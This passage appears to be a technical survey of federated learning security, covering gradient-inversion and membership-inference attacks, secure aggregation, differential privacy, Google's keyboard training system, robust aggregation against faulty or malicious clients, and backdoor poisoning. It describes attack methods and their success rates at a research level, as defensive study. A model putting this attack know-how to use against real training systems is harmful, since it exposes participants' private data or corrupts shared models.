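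When division does not work, an attacker can guess the data, calculate the update that guess would produce, and adjust the guess until its update matches the real one. Extra local steps also make this harder, because the server receives only the total change, not the models in between. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, attacked updates from batches of four small photographs. They measured the visual difference between the original and recovered images on a scale where 0 means identical, and judged anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. The difference was 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight.

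Du and colleagues also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, some different batch produces the same gradient. A hundred colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels contain 1.2 million numbers, so an attacker cannot identify them exactly from the gradient of a million-parameter model alone. An attacker who knows what photographs usually look like can still rule out many of the other batches that would produce the same gradient.

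### How much attackers recover in practice

What shared updates reveal depends on who is attacking. Li and colleagues distinguish honest-but-curious participants, who follow the protocol but analyse everything they receive, from active ones, who may break the rules. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server on images, and *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) did the same for text. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) studied a curious client that sees only the combined update. Diana and colleagues tested attacks by a malicious server, which sends out a model designed to expose the data.

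| | Data and model | Attacker | Records combined | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valadi and colleagues | Photographs, five modern image models | Curious server | 1 | Coarse shapes from one model, at most traces of colour from the others |
| Li and Li | Long film reviews, GPT-J-6B | Curious server | 16 | Text scoring 76 out of 100 for overlap with the original |
| Shrikanth and colleagues | Short film-review sentences, Pythia-160M | Curious client | 128, from four clients | 78% of sentences, word for word |
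| Diana and colleagues | Census records, small fully connected network | Malicious server | 2,048 | All records, in 11 rounds |

The image result is reassuring because Valadi and colleagues gave the attacker several advantages, including the correct labels and batches of one image. The attacks also failed against three object-detection models when clients trained them in the usual way. However, the researchers did not test malicious servers or attackers who had trained another model on similar images, and they say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

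Text is more exposed, partly because it consists of a limited set of words, so an attacker can build a candidate sentence and check whether its gradient fits the update. Li and Li's method recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, and taking several local steps did not prevent leakage. Shrikanth and colleagues subtracted each sentence they recovered from the combined update, which made others easier to find and raised the total from 51 sentences to 100. Their success rate fell to about 42% with 512 very short sentences and approached zero in much larger combinations. Their full method also works only on language models with a particular internal design. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered text from the combined updates of two users who were training only small matrices added to a model, which adapts it with less computation.

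The attack on census records requires a malicious server. The server alters the model so that different neurons respond to different records, and uses an algebraic test to identify which recovered records are correct. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that such attacks are not a serious threat, because clients can run statistical checks on a model before training it. Diana and colleagues consider their attack harder to detect than an earlier one, but it gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights, which a client could notice by inspecting the model.

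Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health-care providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the model's weights might expose one provider's patient information to the other, and the project was not extended. Swedish regulators have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks.

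### Membership inference

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Finding this out is called membership inference, and it can be harmful in itself. If a model was trained only on patients from an HIV clinic, for example, membership reveals a diagnosis. The attack usually relies on models fitting their training records better than new ones, so an unusually small error on someone's record is evidence that it was in the training data.

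*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) measures this risk for a shared summary of blood donors' immune cells. The attacker checks how accurately the summary reconstructs a donor's data, since the reconstruction tends to be more accurate for donors whose data went into the summary. The attack's AUROC measures the leakage. Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* that uneven client data increase the risk. Some researchers argue that causal models reduce it.

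### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates to calculate their average. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server this sum without revealing the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Marcedone, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) describes the standard protocol.

In a simple example, three hospitals, A, B and C, have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks are 35 for A and B, 62 for A and C, and 18 for B and C. All totals wrap around at 100, so −10 becomes 90.

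| | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 4 | +35 +62 | 1 |
| Hospital B | 7 | −35 +18 | 90 |
| Hospital C | 1 | −62 −18 | 21 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each number a client sends looks as random to the server as the masks, but the masks cancel when the server adds the numbers together. A real update has a separate mask for every parameter, and each pair of clients generates its masks from a short shared seed.

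If hospital C drops out, A and B's numbers add up to 91 instead of 11, because C's masks no longer cancel theirs. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) prepares for this with secret sharing. Before sending anything, each client splits its secrets into pieces and distributes them. More than half of the clients must combine their pieces to recover a secret, and a smaller group learns nothing. The remaining hospitals can help the server recover the uncancelled masks, 62 and 18, and subtract them.

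Once the server knows C's masks, it can remove them from C's message if that message arrives late, and read C's update. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that the server may recover a client's private mask if its update arrived, or the secret behind its shared masks if it did not, but never both. Recovering the shared masks becomes a major bottleneck when there are many clients.

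The sum can still reveal a lot. Hospital A can subtract its own 4 from the total and learn that B and C contributed 8 between them. If C then told A its number, A would know B's. A malicious server could run fake clients alongside a single real one and subtract their updates to find the real client's. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack works on the combined update, so secure aggregation would not stop it.

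A sum of many clients' updates can still expose one client's update in places where the others contributed nothing, such as the parameters for a rare word. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing each element of the sum only if enough clients have a nonzero value for it. But the protocol reveals to the server which elements each client changed so that it can count them, and that may expose something about the client's data. Hiding individual updates also makes it harder for the server to filter out malicious ones.

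### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a result, whatever else they know. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a training method that includes some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one person barely changes the probability of any result. δ allows a small exception and should be much less than one divided by the number of people. In the table, δ is zero and the attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a particular person took part.

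| ε | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Attacker's belief can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. But an ε of 10 promises very little on paper.

Training usually achieves the guarantee by clipping and then adding noise. Clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit C:

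u ← u × min(1, C/‖u‖)

Without the clipping limit C, an unusual client could affect the total so much that no fixed amount of noise would hide it. The server then adds up the n clipped updates, adds random noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter, and divides by n. Here z is the noise multiplier. Each round reveals a little more about the clients' data, so longer training needs more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

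Clipping alone would not protect the patient in the first example, because it shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so dividing them still gives 72 and 4.1. Shrikanth and colleagues also found that clipping made no difference to their attack. Every amount of noise they tested, however, reduced the number of exactly recovered sentences to zero.

### Who adds the noise

With central noise, participants must trust the server to add the noise and not misuse the updates it sees before doing so. With local noise, each client adds enough noise to hide its own update before sending it. With distributed noise, each client adds a small share, and secure aggregation ensures the server sees only the sum.

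The table compares them for 10,000 clients, with both the clipping limit and the noise multiplier set to 1.

| | Noise each client adds | Noise in the average | What clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 0.0001 | The server |
| Distributed | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Secure aggregation, and most clients to add their share |
| Local | 1 | 0.01 | Their own software |

Local noise requires the least trust but makes the average 100 times noisier than central noise does, and matching the central level would take 100 million clients. Distributed noise avoids this problem in simple sums, but Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* that such methods cannot match central noise on some harder problems. The total noise can also be too small if clients drop out after adding their shares.

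A differential privacy guarantee can cover one record or everything a person contributes. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that protecting a whole user is natural for phones, because each phone already keeps one person's data together. Protecting a whole hospital this way would make the average much noisier. With a noise multiplier of 5, the noise in an average over 6,500 phones is less than a thousandth of the clipping limit, but over ten hospitals it is half the limit. A hospital can instead clip each patient's contribution. In an average over 1,000 patients, the same multiplier gives noise of 0.005 times the limit.

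### Google's keyboard models

Google has used federated learning for years to train the language models in Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the older system, phones calculated their own updates, and some training runs used secure aggregation with distributed noise. Owners could check the software on their phones with considerable effort, but they could not verify what the server did.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, which uses trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it. A key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to programs that Google has listed in a public log. A listed program then trains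 the model, adds the noise centrally and releases only the results.

The training data thus leave the phone, although federated learning was originally meant to keep them there. Google now defines federated learning by clients' control over who may process their data and how, rather than by where the processing happens.

Uploading the data first makes training much more flexible. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. It can also space out each phone's contributions. By round 5,000 of training an English model, a phone could have taken part up to eight times in the old system but three times in the new one, and the noise multiplier needed for the same privacy guarantee fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

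Daly and colleagues tested an English model from the new system against the existing one, with 3.5 million devices in each group. They report privacy on a scale called zCDP, on which lower numbers are better. The new model's figure was 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the old one. A zCDP of ρ guarantees an ε of at most

ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

so with δ at one in ten billion, ε is about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the old one. These values allow for rare results that reveal an unusual amount. For the kind of noise Google used, an attacker starting from even odds could correctly tell whether a phone took part at most 63% of the time with the new model, compared with 71% with the old one.

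The stronger privacy guarantee did not measurably slow typing or make people change the keyboard's suggestions more often. Both models were trained with noise, so comparing them does not show the full effect of privacy protection on performance. The models were also small, with at most 10 million parameters.

Users of the new system no longer have to trust Google's servers to follow the rules, but they do have to trust the processors, the software on their phones that checks the public log, and outside experts to read the programs listed there. The hardware also has flaws. Bell-Clark and colleagues, who work at Google, found several side channels in the platform, which are indirect signals that an insider could use to get around the privacy guarantee. They showed how extra noise could block two of them. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) nevertheless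 argue that the alternatives are worse: adding noise on each device requires too much of it, adding it centrally requires an honest company, and cryptographic aggregation is hard to scale and vulnerable to fake clients.

### What the finished model remembers

Secure aggregation and trusted hardware restrict who can see the training process, but neither changes the resulting model. A language model may memorise a rare sentence and repeat it to a user who types the first few words. *FedMPQ* (2024) notes that attackers can also use a trained model to infer membership or reconstruct training data. Of the protections described here, only differential privacy limits this, because it requires that any output be almost as likely if any one person had never taken part.

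The limit is weaker for information that several people share. If five members of a family have typed the same door code on their phones, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each phone becomes a guarantee of only ε = 5 for the code. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about people in general. If a model learns from hospital records that smokers have a higher risk of lung disease, an insurer could use this against a smoker whose records were never in the data.

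## Faulty and malicious participants

Suppose five hospitals are training a model with a single parameter, and in one round they send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −100. The mean is −19.2, so one hospital has reversed the direction of training for all of them. The median is 1.0, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, is 0.97.

A hospital might send −100 because of a software bug, a mix-up in its labels or a hacker. Researchers call a client that may send anything, through fault or malice, a Byzantine participant. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Federated averaging offers no protection, because a single client can move the average by any distance. A robust aggregation rule limits the influence of a minority of bad updates.

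### The main rules

Let n be the number of clients and f the number of bad ones that the server wants to withstand. Real updates have many parameters, and the best-known rules handle them in different ways:

- The coordinate median takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the single update with the lowest total.
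- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. It does not square the distances, so a very distant update pulls no harder than a nearby one.

In the example, Krum compares each update with its two nearest neighbours. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −100 scores more than 20,000, so Krum picks 1.0. With a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is also 1.0.

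A careful attacker can push the model in the same direction every round with updates that look normal, rather than sending an obvious outlier such as −100. Honest updates vary because each client works from a random batch of its records, and the attacker can stay within that spread. Momentum makes this harder to hide. Each client sends a running average of its gradients, m ← βm + (1 − β)g, instead of the latest gradient g. With β = 0.9, independent random noise shrinks to about 23% of its original size, so a steady push stands out more.

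*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adds another step. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself. In the example, the four honest updates all become 1.0 and −100 becomes −24.3, so the trimmed mean is exactly 1.0.

The test used handwritten digits and 17 clients, four of them bad, with a very different mix of digits at each client. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across five kinds of attack. Bucketing, an older method, averages the updates within small random groups before applying the rule.

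| | Rule alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Coordinate median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |

Guessing would score about 10%, and training without attackers reached 98%. Averaging with neighbours therefore greatly improved every rule, but the attacks still lowered scores by about 20 points or more.

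All these rules depend on comparing individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Privacy noise can also make honest and bad updates harder to tell apart, as Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) note in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*.

### A general definition

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues also gave a definition that covers all four rules. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any updates x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them,

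‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

Here x̄_S is the average of the updates in S. If S contains the honest clients, the left side is the rule's squared error and the right side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. The condition has to hold for every such S because the honest clients' identities are unknown. In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.005. The trimmed mean's squared error is 0.22 times that, while the plain average's is more than 80,000 times as large and would grow without limit if the bad update did.

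No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose eight of ten clients send 0, two send 1, and the rule has to withstand two bad clients. If the clients sending 1 are bad, the honest ones all agree, so the rule must output 0. If two of the clients sending 0 are bad instead, the honest average is 0.25, with a variance of 0.1875. The rule still outputs 0 because it receives the same values, so its squared error is 0.0625. This is a third of the variance, which matches the bound for n = 10 and f = 2.

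When bad clients are rare, the trimmed mean's κ is close to this minimum, up to a constant factor. For Krum and both medians, κ stays roughly constant however small the share of bad clients. Averaging with neighbours first gives a new κ of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which shrinks as bad clients become rarer. If more than one client in nine is bad, however, this limit is above the original κ, so the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement. The experiment showed gains outside this guarantee, with four bad clients in 17.

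### Why uneven data make the problem harder

Suppose the fifth hospital in the example is honest, has most of the nursing-home patients, and sends 3.0. The correct average is 1.4, but the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean is 1.03. Both rules nearly remove the hospital's information about those patients. A malicious hospital could also send 3.0, and the numbers alone would not distinguish it from the honest one.

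The coordinate median can fail even when every client is honest. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of every parameter is zero, so the model does not change.

Attackers can also exploit uneven data without sending anything unusual. In a mimic attack, they copy one honest client's update, which makes that client count several times over. In the experiment with 17 clients, this reduced the coordinate median's accuracy to 64%.

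Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, using images of handwritten digits and small photographs. Under attacks meant to ruin the model for handwritten digits, accuracy averaged 62% with plain averaging, 58% with Krum, 59% with the trimmed mean, 73% with the coordinate median and 92% with FLTrust. FLTrust was also the only defence to average about 80% on uneven data. It trains its own model on a small clean dataset held by the server, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to that model's. A group of hospitals that cannot share records may have no such dataset.

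### How many bad clients are too many

If half the clients are bad, no method can tell which half to believe. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that uneven data lower this limit. They describe the unevenness with two numbers, G and B, such that for every setting of the model's parameters the honest clients satisfy

average of ‖client's gradient − average gradient‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖average gradient‖²

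G covers the disagreement that remains at the best shared model, where the average gradient is zero. B covers the extra disagreement away from that point. In the two-client example used to explain client drift, the gradients at the best shared value are 9 and −9, so G² must be at least 81. B cannot be zero either, because one client's loss is nine times as steep as the other's and their gradients move further apart as the parameter changes.

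The theorem says that a method can guarantee an error of at most ε only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The error is the model's average loss on the honest clients' data minus that of the best possible model, and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. The table shows the factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for 20 clients.

| Bad clients | B² = 0 | B² = 2 | Ratio |
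|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | no limit | – |

With B² = 2, the threshold is a quarter of the clients, so five malicious or faulty clients out of 20 are enough to defeat any method. With three such clients, the minimum error is 1.75 times what it would be at B = 0.

To see why, suppose the loss of five hospitals rises steeply on either side of some value z, the loss of a second five rises steeply on either side of 0, and the loss of the remaining ten is lowest at 0 but almost flat. The server knows that five hospitals may be lying, but not which. The best model for the honest hospitals is close to z if the second five are lying, but 0 if the first five are, so any answer is badly wrong in one of the two cases. With a B² of 2, the ten hospitals' loss can be flat enough for z to be any distance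 from 0, so the possible error is unlimited.

This is a worst case, so a method might cope with five bad clients on a particular dataset. But Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues found a similar limit in an experiment with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit. Even with neighbour averaging, all four main rules failed once more than a quarter of the clients were bad. The theory suggests that better rules could withstand a somewhat larger share of bad clients, because no known rule has the lowest possible κ.

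### When plain averaging is safer

Many faults are much milder than the worst case. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that follow the protocol but have wrong labels, such as email users who mark spam as genuine. A wrong label can distort a client's gradient by only a limited amount. When honest clients have very different data, their gradients may differ from the average by about as much as the distorted ones do.

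Peng and colleagues proved that, in that case, plain averaging leaves an error proportional to δ², where δ is the share of clients with wrong labels, and that no practical method can do better by more than a constant factor. Their limit on the trimmed mean's error is proportional to δ²/(1 − 2δ)². If 30% of clients have wrong labels, dividing by (1 − 2δ)² makes this limit 6.25 times as large.

In one set of experiments, one client in ten had wrong labels. Plain averaging was the most accurate method when each class of images belonged to a single client. When the data were spread evenly across clients and the model was a simple linear classifier, plain averaging did noticeably worse than the robust rules. So the best rule depends on how much the clients' data differ and on what might go wrong.

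### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misreads a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign carries a certain sticker. The malicious client also trains the model to do its normal job, so accuracy on ordinary test data hardly changes.

Robust aggregation rules are designed to catch updates that are far from the rest, but a backdoor update can be close to them. Much of it resembles an honest update, and the remainder can fall within the normal differences between clients. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small photographs, the simplest backdoor worked on an average of 74% of inputs with the trigger across the defences. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 69.7%, compared with 71.2% without an attack, so a server operator who monitored only accuracy would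 have had little reason to suspect one.

The next table gives their results for handwritten digits, averaged over seven targeted attacks, most of them backdoors.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 90% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 89% | 69% |
| Geometric median | 95% | 63% |
| Coordinate median | 90% | 42% |
| Krum | 88% | 29% |
| FLAME | 95% | 22% |
| FLTrust | 94% | 19% |

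The trimmed mean and geometric median gave little protection. Krum stopped more attacks because it keeps only one update, but this can reduce ordinary accuracy. In one setting with uneven data, its accuracy was 76%, compared with 95% for plain averaging. FLAME, designed to stop backdoors, groups updates by direction, shrinks the large ones and adds noise. Attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time against the best defences.

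An attacker can use the same approach to make a model unfair. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep overall accuracy close to normal while worsening the model's treatment of some groups. Distance-based rules do not measure fairness, so the paper proposes weighting updates by a fairness score instead.

### How realistic the attackers are

Many of these experiments assume that a large share of clients is malicious. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* that an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to compromise 25% of the clients of Google's keyboard, which has about a billion installations. They instead tested plain averaging with at most one compromised client in 1,000.

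| | No attack | Wrong data, 0.1% of clients | Malicious updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That seems right when clients have wrong data, but losing ten points of accuracy to one malicious client in 10,000 is a serious failure. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because clipping long updates protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. With clipping, attacks by 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

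*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) still assumes that 10% to 40% of 200 clients are malicious. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that malicious clients can affect a round only if the server selects them. If a server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four among the ten almost every time. They found that under more realistic conditions, attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several stopped working or visibly damaged ordinary accuracy. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they listed, only three offered a robust aggregation rule.

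These arguments mostly concern phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues also thought malicious updates unlikely among hospitals and banks, which sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. But a hospital can still send faulty updates by accident, and in a federation of four hospitals, one faulty member is 25% of the clients.

### The cost to honest hospitals

Protecting against more bad clients also means ignoring more honest ones. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves this from the definition of (f, κ)-robustness. If six of ten hospitals send 0 and four send 1, a rule that can withstand four bad clients must output 0. If all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.4, and the rule has ignored the four hospitals in the minority. But a server that expects too few bad clients leaves itself open to attack.

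Training methods meant to help clients that the model serves badly can make those clients look more suspicious. One method multiplies each client's update by a power of its loss, so that clients with large errors have more influence. With a power of 1, a hospital whose loss is three times as high as the others' sends an update three times as large for the same change in the model. *FUSE* (2026) points out that a server looking only at size cannot tell this update from one that an attacker has enlarged. The paper's solution again requires a small trusted dataset on the server.

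Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested eight aggregation rules on real medical data from groups of four to six clients, each a hospital or region. Many of the rules hardly apply to groups this small. Krum needs at least five clients to withstand a single bad one. With four clients, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, and no robust rule can withstand two bad ones.

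Giving larger hospitals more weight, as federated averaging does, can also let one hospital control the result. In a collection of skin images from six centres, one centre held 53.4% of the training data. If each centre's weight matches its share of the data, the weighted median always equals that centre's update, regardless of the other five. When that centre was malicious, both the weighted median and the weighted geometric median failed.

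Without weights, the robust rules discounted whichever hospital sent the most unusual updates. In the heart disease data, this was the smallest member, a Swiss hospital with 6% of the records. In the breast cancer and skin data, larger institutions tended to lose influence, so the federation made less use of some of its richest sources of data.

For each attack, Malkani also trained a matching model without the malicious hospital, to separate the damage done by the attack from the effect of losing that hospital's honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, aggregation rules that ignored size lost 7.5 to 10.4 points of accuracy because its data were missing, and another 2.3 to 3.8 because of the attack. In the heart disease data, losing the largest hospital's records lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points, and the attack made little further difference. A better aggregation rule could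 not have prevented most of these losses.

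## Why privacy and resistance to bad participants conflict

A robust aggregation rule compares clients' updates, but privacy protections make individual updates hard to compare. Secure aggregation hides them from the server. Local noise leaves them visible but makes honest updates differ so much that a malicious one may not stand out.

### Updates the server cannot see

If the five hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −100 using secure aggregation, the server learns only the sum, −96. It can calculate the mean, −19.2, but not the median or the trimmed mean, which require the separate values. The masks do not stop the attack, because a malicious hospital can mask −100 just like any other number. Even if the sum looks suspicious, the server cannot tell which hospital to leave out, a limitation that *CQSA* (2026) also notes.

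### Updates buried in noise

Clients that do not trust the server can instead add noise to their own updates. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, combined local noise with a robust rule. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every client.
2. Each honest client calculates a gradient for each record in a random batch, shrinks any gradient longer than C, and averages them.
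3. The client adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends the result.
4. The server combines the updates with a robust rule and moves the model.

The full version, Safe-DSHB, also uses momentum. Boudou and colleagues study a simpler version without it, Safe-DSGD. If each client uses all of its m records in each of T rounds, the training is (ε, δ)-differentially private when

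σ = 2C√(2T ln(1/δ)) / (mε)

With C = 1, T = 100, δ = 0.00001, m = 1,000 and ε = 1, σ is about 0.096. The client adds noise of this size to every parameter. In a model with a million parameters, the noise has a length of about 0.096 × √1,000,000 = 96, while the gradient has a length of at most 1.

Two honest updates would then be about 136 apart, almost entirely because of noise. Suppose a malicious client adds no noise and sends an update of length 90 in a harmful direction. Its distance from each honest update is about √(96² + 90²) = 132, so it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other. Krum, which chooses the update with the nearest neighbours, would pick the malicious one.

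The coordinate median has a similar problem. If a fifth of the clients send a very high value for every parameter, the median moves to roughly the 62nd percentile of the honest values, about 0.03 above their centre. Over a million parameters, this adds up to an error of length 31. Recruiting more clients would reduce the random error in an average but would not remove this bias if a fifth of them were still malicious.

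More records per client help a lot. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the noise would have a length of about 1.

### A rule designed for noisy updates

Allouah and colleagues designed a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, or SMEA. For every possible subset of n − f updates, the server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. It keeps the subset whose largest variance is smallest, and averages the updates in it:

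S* = argmin over |S| = n − f of λ_max(covariance of the updates in S)

λ_max is the largest variance in any direction. Privacy noise spreads over all directions, but malicious clients do the most damage when they all shift their updates in the same direction. Suppose 1,000 clients train a model with ten parameters, and the noise has a variance of 1 in each direction. If a tenth of the clients shift their updates by 4 in the same direction, the total variance rises by only 14%, from 10 to 11.44. The variance in that direction more than doubles, from 1 to 2.44, which is much easier to detect.

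The rule helps less when only a few clients train a large model. Sixteen noisy updates can differ in at most 15 independent directions, so each direction contains a lot of noise. In the million-parameter example, the standard deviation would be at least about 24 in some direction, still far larger than any honest client's gradient.

Checking every subset is also slow. Seven clients, of whom three may be bad, give 35 subsets, but 100 clients, of whom ten may be bad, give about 17 trillion. Allouah and colleagues therefore tested the rule on a model with only 69 parameters, using seven clients, three of them malicious. Accuracy was around 80% at ε = 1.14 and ε = 0.32, and around 75% at ε = 0.19.

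### The cost of requiring both

Allouah and colleagues proved that any method that is both private and robust in this setting can have an error, on some datasets, of at least the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

Here d is the number of parameters and G measures how uneven the clients' data are. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term comes from privacy alone, and the last comes from robustness alone. The middle term appears only when the method has to provide both, because it is zero when there are no bad clients or when ε is unlimited.

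The middle term is f/d times the first, which comes from privacy alone. With four bad clients and a million parameters, the middle term is tiny by comparison. But reaching this limit requires a rule such as SMEA. For the median and other common rules, the known guarantee multiplies the middle term by d, making it f times as large as the first. In practice, much of the conflict arises because no available rule is both fast and accurate under heavy noise.

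The theorem as stated also requires very strong privacy. With 20 clients holding 1,000 records each, ε must be below about 0.015. According to the paper, this condition could be dropped in exchange for a slightly weaker bound.

The conflict arises only when clients don't trust the server. Allouah and colleagues cite work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when a trusted server adds the noise. This makes sense because differential privacy limits how much any one record, including a malicious one, can change the result.

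### When more privacy narrows the gap

The lower bound applies to error on the training records. In 2026, Boudou and colleagues studied the generalisation error, the difference between a model's error on its training records and its error on new records from the same clients. They found that, for generalisation error, privacy and resistance to bad participants conflict when privacy is weak but not when it is strong.

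Malicious clients can use membership inference to attack the model. In the worst case, they know every record in an honest client's dataset except one. They watch the noisy updates for several rounds and guess whether the remaining record is in the dataset. They then push the model in one direction if they think it is, and in the opposite direction if they think it is not. The final model therefore depends heavily on a single record and is likely to generalise poorly.

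Noise makes it harder for the attackers to guess whether the record is present, but it also lets them push further without the robust rule removing them. When privacy is weak, they still have a good chance of guessing correctly, so adding noise mainly helps them and the gap can grow. When privacy is strong, they can barely tell whether the record is present. Differential privacy then guarantees that changing one record alters the expected loss by at most (e^ε − 1 + δ) times the largest possible loss. This limit is about 11% of the largest possible loss at ε = 0.1, but 172% at ε = 1, which is too high to restrict the change at all.

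Boudou and colleagues tested this with seven clients, one of them malicious, and 200 training records per honest client. On simulated data and handwritten digits, the gap in loss first rose and then fell as they added noise. Results for a neural network trained on small photographs were harder to interpret but broadly similar. The table gives accuracy on the digits, with ε calculated from the noise formula for δ = 0.00001.

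| ε | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 79.9% | 77.1% |
| 3.4 | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.7 | 54.9% | 52.7% |
| 0.85 | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| 0.42 | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| 0.11 | 10.2% | 10.1% |

With the strongest privacy, the gap almost vanished because the model had learned nothing and was guessing, so its small generalisation error was of little use. Boudou and colleagues also note that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where the conflict remains.

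### Comparing encrypted updates

In *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023) argue that a system cannot be private, robust and efficient at once under worst-case assumptions, so its designers should state which goal they have relaxed. Hospital federations tend to choose privacy and efficiency. The paper cites an experiment in which poisoning a tenth of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance.

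Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so no noise has to be added before the comparison, but it is less efficient. In one system described in the paper, calculating a trimmed mean for nine clients and 713,000 parameters took over two minutes, 110 times as long as encrypted aggregation without a robust rule. Using only some of the clients reduced this to 39 seconds. The clients had to trust the server to follow the protocol.

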